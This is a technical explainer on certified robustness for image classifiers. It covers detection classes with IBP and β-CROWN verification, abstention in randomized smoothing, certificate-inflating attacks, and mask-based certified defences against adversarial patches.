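During training, L_abstain lets the network either classify an input correctly or reject it, as the max does during verification. The two other terms discourage the network from rejecting everything. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between accuracy on clean images and certified robustness.

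Nobody can compute the two worst cases exactly for a large network, so training minimises upper bounds on them, calculated from the same intervals the verifier uses. Baharlouei and colleagues also leave the detection classes out of the comparison when they bound L_abstain, so that the loss doesn't penalise a high score for a detection class as it does a high score for a wrong class.

They begin training with λ₁ and λ₂ at zero, then switch on the full loss and gradually raise ε from zero to its final value. The final ε is slightly above the one used in testing (8.8/255 for a test at 8/255, and 17.8/255 for a test at 16/255). Training on CIFAR-10 takes 3,200 epochs.

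### Several detection classes

In the last hidden layer, the images that score higher for a detection class than for a given competing class all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Attacks may lie on several sides of the genuine images, in which case one flat boundary cannot separate the two groups. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with samples on a line. A third are genuine and cluster around 0, a third are attacks around −10, and a third are attacks around 10. A detector with one detection class can divide the line at only one point, so it either misses one group of attacks or rejects nearly all the genuine samples. Either way, it misclassifies about a third of all samples. With two detection classes, it can divide the line at −5 and 5. They report an error rate under 10% for this case, and working out the integrals gives about 0.5%.

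With several detection classes, the network rejects an image when any of them has the highest score, and the verifier takes the weighted average over y and all of them. To choose the weights, the program finds the worst corner of the box for the current weights, moves weight towards the classes that score well at that corner, and repeats. The work grows in proportion to the number of detection classes. (The paper's Theorem 1 has the sign of the final inequality the wrong way round; the proof in its appendix has it right.)

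An extra layer that merges all the detection classes into one would give the same outputs, but the verifier would then have to compute an interval for each class's score separately before merging, which loses the connection between the scores. In a toy test with 400 points, IBP certified 14 points through the detection classes of a two-layer network and could not verify 13. On an equivalent three-layer network with one detection class, it certified 8 points through the detection class and could not verify 21.

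Adding more detection classes does not always help, because they can collapse into one. In the example on a line, training can get stuck with both detection classes cutting at 5. Neither then catches the attacks around −10, and no small adjustment reduces the loss. On CIFAR-10 with shallow networks, results improved as the number of detection classes rose from one to four and then declined, and the network did worse with ten than with one.

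The remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss when a detection class is little used. For each detection class, the training program averages the verifier's weight on that class across a batch of images and all the wrong classes. If the average falls below a set minimum, the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. With this penalty, shallow networks performed about equally well with four to ten detection classes. The authors recommend using as many detection classes as ordinary classes, so that developers don't have to search for the best number.

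### A tighter verifier

IBP is fast enough to run at every training step, but a slower verifier can certify more images on the finished network. Baharlouei and colleagues adapted one such verifier, β-CROWN, which tracks how each neuron depends on the input.

The difficult neurons are those whose input can be either negative or positive. A ReLU outputs its input v when v is positive and 0 otherwise, so if v can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the output is not a straight line. β-CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.75 × (v + 1), which touches the true output at both ends of the interval. The lower line is α × v, where the verifier can choose any α between 0 and 1. Sums of straight lines are straight lines, so the bounds remain formulas in terms of the pixels. In the earlier example of two neurons that copy the same input, the two formulas cancel and the verifier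 finds the correct difference of 0.

The verifier can also split such a neuron into two cases, one with a negative input and one with a positive input. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, and the verifier must prove both. N such neurons can produce up to 2^N cases, so the verifier works through them in order of priority. The bound uses additional numbers β to account for which case applies. For a network with detection classes, the verifier adjusts α, β and the class weights together. Any values of these give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as a bound reaches zero.

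### The measured errors

Baharlouei and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with six-layer networks. The rows without a detection class are ordinary certified classifiers, trained with IBP, IBP-CROWN (IBP combined with linear bounds), or, at 8/255 only, a method by Balunovic and Vechev. Standard error is the share of clean images that the network does not label correctly. Verified error is the share of images that lack a classification certificate for the ordinary classifiers, or a detection certificate for the others.

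| Budget | Method | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | IBP | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | IBP-CROWN | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| 8/255 | Balunovic and Vechev | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| 8/255 | One detection class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several detection classes, verified with IBP | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 8/255 | Several detection classes, verified with β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | IBP | 68.97% | 78.12% |
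| 16/255 | IBP-CROWN | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| 16/255 | One detection class | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several detection classes, verified with IBP | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several detection classes, verified with β-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

At the same perturbation budget, a detection certificate is easier to get than a certificate of correct classification. Compared with the best ordinary classifier, adding one detection class lowers the verified error by 3.3 points at 8/255 and 8.9 points at 16/255, and raises the standard error by 1.6 and 0.3 points. Even the best of these networks labels barely half of the clean images correctly, while Tramèr mentions an uncertified detector with 95% accuracy on the same images.

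Using several detection classes instead of one lowers the verified error by a further 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255 when IBP verifies both networks. The paper's introduction claims a gain of more than 5 points on CIFAR-10, which fits these figures only if β-CROWN verifies the network with several classes and IBP verifies the network with one. Part of that gain therefore comes from the better verifier. In a separate comparison on shallow networks, β-CROWN increased the certified share by 1 to 2 points.

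The 57.55% figure also needs some caution. The same paper reports an attack using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard method that alters the pixels a little at a time. At 8/255, it succeeded on 60.29% of images against the network with several detection classes. An attack can't succeed on more images than the verifier leaves uncertified, so the two numbers can't both be right for one network if they count success in the same way. They may come from different networks, since the standard errors differ slightly (56.44% and 56.72%). The IBP figure of 61.45% doesn't conflict with the attack result.

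### When the verified error is lower than the standard error

At 16/255, the network with several detection classes gives 66.25% of clean images something other than their correct label, but only 64.57% of images lack a certificate. This could not happen with an ordinary classifier, because a clean image that it mislabels can never have a certificate of correct classification.

With a detection class, an image can have a certificate even if the network rejects its clean version, because the condition requires only that the network assign every image in the set, including the clean one, to y or a. Such an image counts as a standard error but not as a verified error. Standard and verified error therefore correspond to the natural and adversarial errors of Laidlaw and Feizi, and neither is the error under the joint criterion.

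The joint error follows from one more quantity. Let r be the share of all test images that have a detection certificate although the network rejects the clean version. An image fails the joint criterion if it has no certificate, or if it has one and the network does not label the clean version correctly. In the second case the network must have rejected the clean version, because the certificate rules out a wrong label. Hence

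joint error = verified error + r.

The paper does not report r, but the published errors give a lower bound. At 16/255, 35.43% of images have a certificate, but only 33.75% are classified correctly when clean. At least 1.68% of images must therefore be certified and rejected when clean, so the joint error is at least 66.25%. With β-CROWN, r is at least 3.44%, and the lower bound on the joint error is still 66.25%. A better verifier cannot reduce this bound, because every standard error is also a failure under the joint criterion.

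The two errors alone give no useful upper bound on the joint error. In principle, the certified images and the correctly labelled ones could have no overlap, which would make the joint error 100%. This is very unlikely, since the loss rewards correct labels on clean and altered versions of the same image. The joint error could be calculated if the table also included the share of clean images that have both a certificate and a correct label.

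The same question arises for the 2021 paper. Baharlouei and colleagues say it uses the condition with the max, which does not penalize rejecting clean images, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* lists it among the works that treat rejecting any perturbed input as acceptable. The CIFAR-10 results of Sheikholeslami and colleagues fit either definition, because their provable errors of 63.63% and 67.92% exceed their natural errors of 55.6% and 66.37%.

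For MNIST with a budget of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues list the 2021 network with a standard error of 4.74% and an attack success rate of 4.15%. A joint error can't be smaller than the standard error, so the attack success rate must leave out at least some rejected clean digits. The 4.15% may be a provable error, since the corresponding entry for CIFAR-10, 63.63%, is identical to the provable error in the 2021 paper. The safest reading is that the 2021 errors leave out rejected clean images and are therefore lower bounds on the joint error. If the 2021 paper did count those images, its figures are the joint errors themselves.

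### The same networks at half the budget

Comparing the two guarantees at the same budget shows only that detection is the easier target. Because of the factor of two, a detector certified at ε should be compared with a classifier certified at ε/2. Tramèr made this comparison on CIFAR-10, using the 2021 network with one detection class as the detector and a network by Zhang and colleagues as the classifier.

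| Certified detection | Certified classification at half the budget |
|---|---|
| 37% at 8/255 | 39% at 4/255 |
| 32% at 16/255 | 33% at 8/255 |

(A provable error of 63.63% would give 36% rather than 37%.) He concludes that with current techniques, robust classification is about twice as hard as robust detection, measured by the perturbation budget covered. A certified detector could have beaten this prediction without making its result suspect, but the 2021 detector did not.

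Wong and Kolter's rule also offers a practical way to turn a certified classifier into a detector. It rejects every input whose label it cannot certify. With a radius of ε/2, the rule meets the joint criterion at ε for every clean image that the classifier can certify at ε/2. The classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 thus becomes a detector that meets the joint criterion at 8/255 for at least 39% of clean images. The detector must compute a certificate for each incoming image, which takes only a few extra passes through the network with interval bounds. The table compares the joint errors of such detectors with the lower bounds for trained detection classes.

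| Detector | Joint error at 8/255 | Joint error at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier that rejects what it cannot certify at half the budget | at most 61% | at most 67% |
| One detection class | at least 63.63% | at least 67.92% |
| Several detection classes, verified with IBP | at least 61.45% | at least 66.25% |
| Several detection classes, verified with β-CROWN | at least 57.55% | at least 66.25% |

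The network with one detection class does worse than the ordinary classifier at both budgets. Several detection classes could do better at 16/255, but by less than one point. At 8/255, a larger gain is possible only if the β-CROWN figure is right, and that figure seems to conflict with the attack results. β-CROWN might also have improved the results of the ordinary classifiers in the comparison.

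A trained detection class has other advantages. The network needs no certificate when it is in use, so it is faster. At 8/255, it also labels 44.4% of clean images correctly with one detection class, compared with 39% for the classifier that rejects whatever it cannot certify. At 16/255 the gap nearly disappears, with 33.6% against 33%.

The ordinary classifiers in these comparisons use training methods from 2018 to 2020, and better classifiers would change the result. The best one in the table is certified on 33.06% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. By the argument above, any classifier certified on more than 33.75% would make a better detector at 16/255, under the joint criterion, than every network with a detection class in the table.

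All of these measurements were made on small images. Baharlouei and colleagues note that certified training, even with the fastest methods such as IBP, is still limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10 because it requires so much computation. They expect that a dataset with many more classes might need far more than the three or four detection classes that worked best on those two.

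## What does an abstention in randomized smoothing guarantee?

*Randomized smoothing* treats the network as a black box, so it avoids the layer-by-layer bounds that confine certified training to small images. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used it to certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could handle at the time.

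A smoothing program abstains when it has drawn too few noisy copies of the input to determine which class would win the vote. Unlike the rejections discussed so far, an abstention involves no check for an attack.

The perturbation set is also new. It contains every image within a given Euclidean distance of x. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 lets the attacker change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by two thirds of a step.

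### Voting under noise

Let f be any classifier. The *smoothed classifier* g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of x and returns the class that f is most likely to output:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and A receives a share p of the votes at x. The attacker then moves the input by a distance D. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but much of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so A's share can't change arbitrarily fast. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier f, among all those that give A a share p at x, gives A the smallest share after the move. It is the one that puts all of B's votes at the far end of the cloud in the direction of the attack, because those points gain the most weight when the cloud shifts. Its boundary is a flat surface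 at right angles to the attack, and A's share after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A still wins as long as this exceeds one half, which is true when D is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

This R is the *certified radius*. With more than two classes, where the winner has share p_A and the runner-up p_B, it becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

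With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, so R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. At D = 1.0, A's share could fall to Φ(2.326 − 2) = 0.628, so A would still win, but by a much smaller margin.

Nobody can certify a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same shares and changes its label just beyond R. A particular network's true radius may still be larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an f whose smoothed label is the same everywhere, although the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

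A larger σ gives larger radii for the same vote shares, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy even though the developers train f on noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They use one procedure to label an input and another to certify it.

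PREDICT labels an input as follows.

1. Run f on n noisy copies and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split their votes at least as unevenly.
3. If that probability is at most α, return the class with the most votes. Otherwise, abstain.

With two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains unless one class gets at least 67 votes out of 100, or 553 out of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α.

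CERTIFY also returns a radius. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then a large fresh sample, usually 100,000, to calculate a lower bound on that class's share. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, it abstains. The bound is correct with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is correct, g gives the returned class to every input within the radius.

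In the example, 99 votes out of 100 for A yield a radius of about 0.67, 990 out of 1,000 yield 0.99, and 99,000 out of 100,000 yield 1.145, close to the true radius of 1.163. Large radii need very large samples even when every vote agrees. At α = 0.001, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes.

Some of CERTIFY's abstentions don't depend on sample size. The procedure counts all votes for other classes as votes for a single runner-up, so it can't certify a top class whose true share is at most one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a bound using the top two classes can still certify such an input. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, this bound gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. CERTIFY abstains on this input however many noisy copies it draws, while PREDICT returns the label once the sample is large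 enough.

### Correct or abstain

The certificate applies to g, which can't be computed exactly, so users run PREDICT, which estimates g's output by sampling. Suppose g labels the clean input x correctly with certified radius R, and an attacker moves x to some x′ less than R away. Then g(x′) is still the correct label y, and with probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns y or abstains. Randomized smoothing therefore certifies correct classification for g, but only detection for PREDICT, with a failure probability of at most α.

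Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain at a high rate. The table shows how often this happens in the example, for the worst possible f and α = 0.001.

| Distance moved | A's share of the vote | Abstains with 100 copies | Abstains with 1,000 copies | Abstains with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
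| 0.5 | 90.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 76.6% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% | 78% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 55.0% | 99% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 1.16 | 50.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

At a distance of 1.0, A usually gets fewer than the 67 votes it needs from 100 copies. With 1,000 copies, it gets fewer than the 553 it needs less than once in a million runs. More copies always help, but the number required grows without limit as the distance approaches the radius.

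In the example, PREDICT is guaranteed to return the correct label in at least 99.9% of runs up to a distance of about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.04 with 1,000 and 1.12 with 10,000. From there to 1.163, the guarantee is only a correct label or an abstention. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the winner keeps a margin over its rivals, which amounts to the same calculation. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a threshold τ on the vote share in this way. A higher τ gives a stricter guarantee and a smaller radius, and fewer inputs qualify.

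The failure probability α applies to each run. An attacker who can submit 1,000 altered images within the radius may get one wrong label on average at α = 0.001. The proof also assumes fresh noise for every run. If a program reuses noise that the attacker knows, the attacker can search for an input on which that noise gives a wrong majority, and the guarantee does not cover this.

There is no reason to expect an abstention outside the radius. In the example, an attacker who moves the input by 2.0 may leave A with only 4.7% of the votes. PREDICT then returns B, and CERTIFY can give B a radius of up to 0.84. PREDICT abstains more than half the time only when the input lies within about 0.22 of the boundary with 100 copies, 0.07 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. An attacker who wants a wrong label can move the input past this strip, which gets narrower as more copies are drawn. *Et Tu Certifications*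 (2023) states that certificates "cannot intrinsically distinguish between clean or adversarial examples".

### Abstentions without an attacker

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on clean ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. The extra copies reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those became correct labels, and the other 7 became wrong ones. The table and main text give an abstention rate of 1% for 10,000 copies, though one sentence in the appendix gives 4%. Close votes are more common on images that g gets wrong, so abstaining has some value as a sign of doubt even though it doesn't detect attacks.

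The abstention rate depends on how consistently f labels noisy copies, and it can be far higher than 12%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. With LLaMA3-8B on one dataset, smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise abstained on 68% of samples, while smoothing with noise shaped to the expected threat abstained on 8%. That difference accounts for most of the 72-point gap in their certified accuracy. On another dataset, the smoothed model was right on only 30% to 42% of samples even before abstentions, so the low certified accuracy came largely from wrong labels.

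How an evaluation treats abstentions also affects how strong a defence appears. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs. Its classification experiment counts every abstention, because an abstention has no valid radius and leaving these inputs out would overstate the guarantee. Its experiments with real attacks require the program to return a label every time. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model gave no answer, and the defence would look good for the same trivial reason as a detector that rejects everything.

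### Rejecting inputs with a small radius

A developer can turn smoothing into a detector by running CERTIFY on each input and rejecting it if the certified radius is below a threshold r. This is the rule from Tramèr's second construction, with a smoothing certificate in place of the search.

As with any check of radius r, an altered input that passes with a wrong label must lie at least R + r from a clean input that has the correct label and radius R (the *R + r rule*). With R = 1.163 and r = 0.5, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1.663 to get a wrong label accepted, unless CERTIFY overstates the radius of the altered input, which happens with probability α.

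Smoothing also avoids the needless rejections of slightly altered inputs that other incomplete certificates can cause. The formula for A's share implies that moving the input by D lowers σ Φ⁻¹(p) by at most D, so an altered input at distance D keeps a radius of at least R − D. In the example, the detector still accepts the altered input and labels it correctly up to a distance of about 0.66, apart from sampling error.

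A clean input passes the test only if its certified radius is at least r, so the detector meets the joint criterion for attacks of size up to 2r on the share of images certified at r. The comparison below uses the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, with the best σ they list for each radius.

| Attack distance | Certified classification | Joint criterion, with r at half the distance | Clean images the classifier labels correctly | Clean images the detector labels correctly |
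|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 49% | 57% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 37% | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | 44% | 29% |

The gain is 12 to 18 points, which more than doubles the certified share at a distance of 3.0. Because the gain follows directly from the factor of two, it is not independent evidence for that factor. The figures come from a sample of 500 images, so each could be off by about two points either way by chance. The classification column describes g, which can't be evaluated exactly, whereas the detector can be run in practice.

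The drawback is that the detector rejects some clean images that its network labels correctly. At r = 0.5, the network labels 67% of clean images correctly, but the correctly labeled images that the detector accepts make up only 49% of all clean images. The false alert ratio, the share of correctly labeled clean images that the detector rejects, is therefore 27%. It rises to 35% at r = 1.0 and 49% at r = 1.5.

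The other drawback is computation time. CERTIFY took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for PREDICT with 100 copies. A detector can take less computation because it only has to decide whether the radius reaches one fixed value r. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote is enough after 40 copies for r = 0.5, 301 copies for r = 1.0 and 5,114 copies for r = 1.5. Inputs near the threshold need far more copies, and if the sample runs out the detector rejects them, including some clean inputs whose true radius is slightly above r.

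*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) exploits this by sampling in stages. The program tries to prove the preset radius with 100 copies and moves on to 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 only if the proof fails. Small radii need only a few samples. Because an error can occur at any of the four stages, each may fail with probability only α/4. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) observes that this even split works poorly when the samples are small. It favours confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them, so the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

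Sampling still takes a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the need for a network trained to cope with noise. Two other papers try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the vote share and subtracts a safety margin. If the result exceeds one half, then with high probability the label matches that of g and holds throughout the stated radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing smoothing certificates with substitutes that take less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs. That is too weak for the R + r rule if the attacker picks the input, because the attacker can look for inputs on which the substitute's estimate is too high. CERTIFY avoids this problem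 because its error probability comes from its own fresh noise and is at most α for every input.

### Rejection inside the vote

Developers can also reject individual noisy copies. This idea builds on *denoised smoothing*, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes as a way to use an ordinary pretrained classifier without retraining it on noise. A second network, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy before it is classified. The proof makes no assumption about f, so it still holds when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier. In more recent versions, the denoiser is a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

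The classifier often has low confidence in its predictions on the denoised copies, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues add a *rejector* that can leave a copy unlabeled.

An invented vote shows how this can help. Suppose A gets 70% of the copies and B gets 30%, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.26. A rejector then discards the doubtful copies, 5 points from A and 15 from B. A now has 65% and B has 15%, and the two-class formula gives 0.36. Discarded copies don't break the proof, because it compares A with each rival class separately. (CERTIFY's single bound would count the discarded copies against A, so this gain requires the bound for the top two classes.)

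On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report considerably better accuracy on clean images without a loss of robustness, especially for medium and large σ. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the improvement appeared with both denoisers they tried. However, the resulting smoothed classifier has no rejection option. The rejections happen inside the vote, and the user always gets a label with a certificate of classification, so the method doesn't detect attacks, despite its name.

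Image segmentation, which labels every pixel separately, has a rule that does pass the rejection on to the user. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the 2021 version by Fischer and colleagues. The program labels a pixel only if the top class receives more than a share τ of the votes, where τ is at least one half, and leaves the pixel blank otherwise. This is equivalent to a radius threshold of r = σ Φ⁻¹(τ). At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, r is 0.17, and no attack smaller than that can change which class wins at a labelled pixel. By the R + r rule, the pixel can't get a different label until the attack reaches 0.34, though it may go blank earlier. The rule suits segmentation because the program can leave a few doubtful pixels at the edge of an object blank and still label the rest of the image.

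### Large changes with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked the certificate as well as the label. Their Shadow Attack is not bound by the distance limit, but it is designed to make changes that a person would not find suspicious. It adjusts the image step by step so that its noisy copies all get the same wrong label. Three penalties keep the change smooth, limit how far it shifts the average of each colour, and make it similar across the colour channels, so that it looks like soft shading.

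On CIFAR-10, the attack found an adversarial image for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. These adversarial images often had larger certified radii than the originals.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
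| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues' summary says that the attack images have larger radii on average, but at the two higher noise levels on ImageNet their radii are smaller. To save computation, the ImageNet attack tried only 10 of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a more thorough search might find larger radii. Vo, Haq and colleagues later also manipulated inputs to receive certificates for wrong labels, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*.

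Given these results, the radius cannot serve as a general test for tampering. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for attack images and 0.47 for natural images, so a threshold high enough to reject the average attack image would also reject the average natural image.

These attack images don't contradict the proof, and Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificate is "still technically correct". A certificate with radius 0.65 means that no image within 0.65 has a different label under g. The original image does have a different label, so it must be further away. By the R + r rule, an attack image with radius 0.65 made from a natural image with radius 0.47 lies at least 1.12 from it, so an attacker limited to shorter distances couldn't have made it.

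A person may barely notice a change of length 1.12, which is about 5 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The mismatch between length and visibility is worse for large images. Brightening a whole 224 by 224 photograph by 8 steps hardly alters how it looks, but the change has a length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. A user who expects that kind of change needs a certificate for a different perturbation set.

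## How is an attack with a patch certified as detectable, and what more does a correct label need?

A sticker on a road sign is another change that Euclidean distance describes badly. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels leaves 98% of an ImageNet photograph unchanged, but the attacker can move its 3,072 colour values from one end of the scale to the other. That is a Euclidean distance of up to 55, while the largest radius in the smoothing results above is 3. Patch defences therefore ignore how far the pixel values move and assume only that the patch's size is limited.

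### Masks that are sure to hide the patch

If defenders knew where the patch was, they could blank out that region and classify the rest, as McCoyd and colleagues point out. But they know only its size, so they have to try many regions.

A *mask* m is a grid with zeros inside one region and ones elsewhere, and the *masked copy* x ⊙ m is the image with that region removed. Suppose the attacker's patch lies entirely inside the region that m removes. The altered image x′ and the clean image x differ only inside the patch, so their masked copies are the same picture:

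x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m.

The network gives both copies the same label, whatever the attacker has drawn. All the proofs with masks below rest on this equation.

A set of masks is *covering* if, for every position the patch can take, at least one mask in the set removes the whole patch. The obvious covering set has one 32 by 32 mask for each of the 37,249 positions, which is far too many. *PatchCleanser* uses fewer, larger masks. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide so that one of them always hides a patch p pixels wide.

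With a patch width of p = 32 pixels and a stride of s = 33, each mask is 64 pixels wide. The mask that starts at pixel 0 ends at pixel 63, so it fully covers any patch that starts at or before pixel 32. The next mask starts at pixel 33, where the first uncovered patch would start. Six starting points in each direction (0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160) are enough for a 224 by 224 image, which gives 36 masks.

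### One-mask agreement certifies detection

The detector labels the incoming image x′ and all its masked copies. If every copy gets the label f(x′), the detector accepts that label. Otherwise it rejects the image.

A clean image x with true label y has a certificate if f(x ⊙ m) = y for every mask m in the covering set. This is *one-mask agreement*. To see why it is enough, suppose the attacker adds a patch and produces x′. Some mask m removes the whole patch, so

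f(x′ ⊙ m) = f(x ⊙ m) = y.

If f(x′) is a wrong label, this copy disagrees with it and the detector rejects x′, even if the attacker controls the labels of the other 35 copies. If no copy disagrees, f(x′) must be y.

The proof never uses f(x), the label of the clean image without a mask. If one-mask agreement holds and f(x) = y, the detector accepts the clean image and the joint criterion holds. If a correctly labelled clean image lacks one-mask agreement, it is uncertified, and the detector rejects it because some copy disagrees with f(x). Certified accuracy under this rule is therefore the same whether or not rejected clean images may count.

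A single copy with a different label breaks the guarantee. Suppose 35 masked copies of a clean dog photograph get the label "dog" and one gets "cat". The attacker can place the patch where only the mask of the "cat" copy hides it, then try to make the network output "cat" for the image and the other 35 copies. If that works, all the labels agree on "cat" and the detector accepts the attacked image.

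McCoyd and colleagues introduced the argument in a slightly different form in their 2020 Minority Reports defence. For 5 by 5 patches on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, they slide a 7 by 7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies. Nine neighbouring copies hide any patch that lies at least two pixels from the edge. Each 3 by 3 block of neighbouring copies votes for a label if the classifier gives that label to all nine, and the detector rejects the image if two different labels get votes. If the nine copies that hide the patch all got the true label on the clean image, they still do, so their block votes for the true label and a vote for any other label triggers a rejection. Voting by block prevents a mistake on a single copy from causing a false alarm.

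This takes one pass through the network per copy. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 photograph, the same scheme would need 36,481 passes.

Xiang and Mittal reduced this computation in 2021 with PatchGuard++, which applies the masks inside the network. Their network first computes a feature map, a grid of intermediate results in which each entry depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ entries in each direction, where r is the width of the region behind an entry and s is the distance between neighbouring regions. For p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 entries. The network computes the feature map once, and the detector then blanks out each 8 by 8 block in turn and repeats only the final step, which takes little computation. Xiang and Mittal report that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++ on CIFAR-10.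 However, networks whose features depend on such small regions classify less accurately. According to *PatchCleanser*, the best certified defences that used them reached about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended networks.

*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) showed that the proof works for any collection of classifiers, even without squares or masks, as long as for every attack in the perturbation set at least one classifier returns the same label as on the clean image. A detector that accepts only unanimous answers then has a certificate for every clean image that all the classifiers label correctly.

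The patch defense uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and can leave some of them out. A 32-pixel patch touches at most 3 tiles in each direction, so 12 × 12 = 144 copies of the image, each missing a different 3 by 3 block of tiles, are enough to ensure that at least one copy leaves out the whole patch. Leaving out a band of 3 tiles over the full height of the image takes only 12 copies, but each copy then lacks 21% of the image instead of 5%.

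### Why a disagreement does not reveal the label

When the masked copies of an attacked image disagree, at least one of them has the right label, but the detector can't tell which. A cleverer program wouldn't solve this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a town has only two bus routes, 11 and 77, and a classifier reads the route from the display. The digits are so far apart that a patch or a mask can hide only one. One digit is enough to identify the route, so both clean displays have one-mask agreement.

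Now the attacker replaces one digit, and the display reads 17. The copy without the first digit gets the label 77 and the copy without the last digit gets the label 11, so the detector rejects the image, as certified. But no program can return the correct label for every such attack, because a single patch can turn either 11 or 77 into 17. One-mask agreement therefore cannot certify a correct label.

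If the routes are 111 and 777, a display of 117 is no longer ambiguous, because an attacker with one patch can produce it from 111 but not from 777. With these routes, the classifier can still identify a clean display after any two digits are removed, which is the extra condition a correct label needs.

### Two-mask agreement certifies the label

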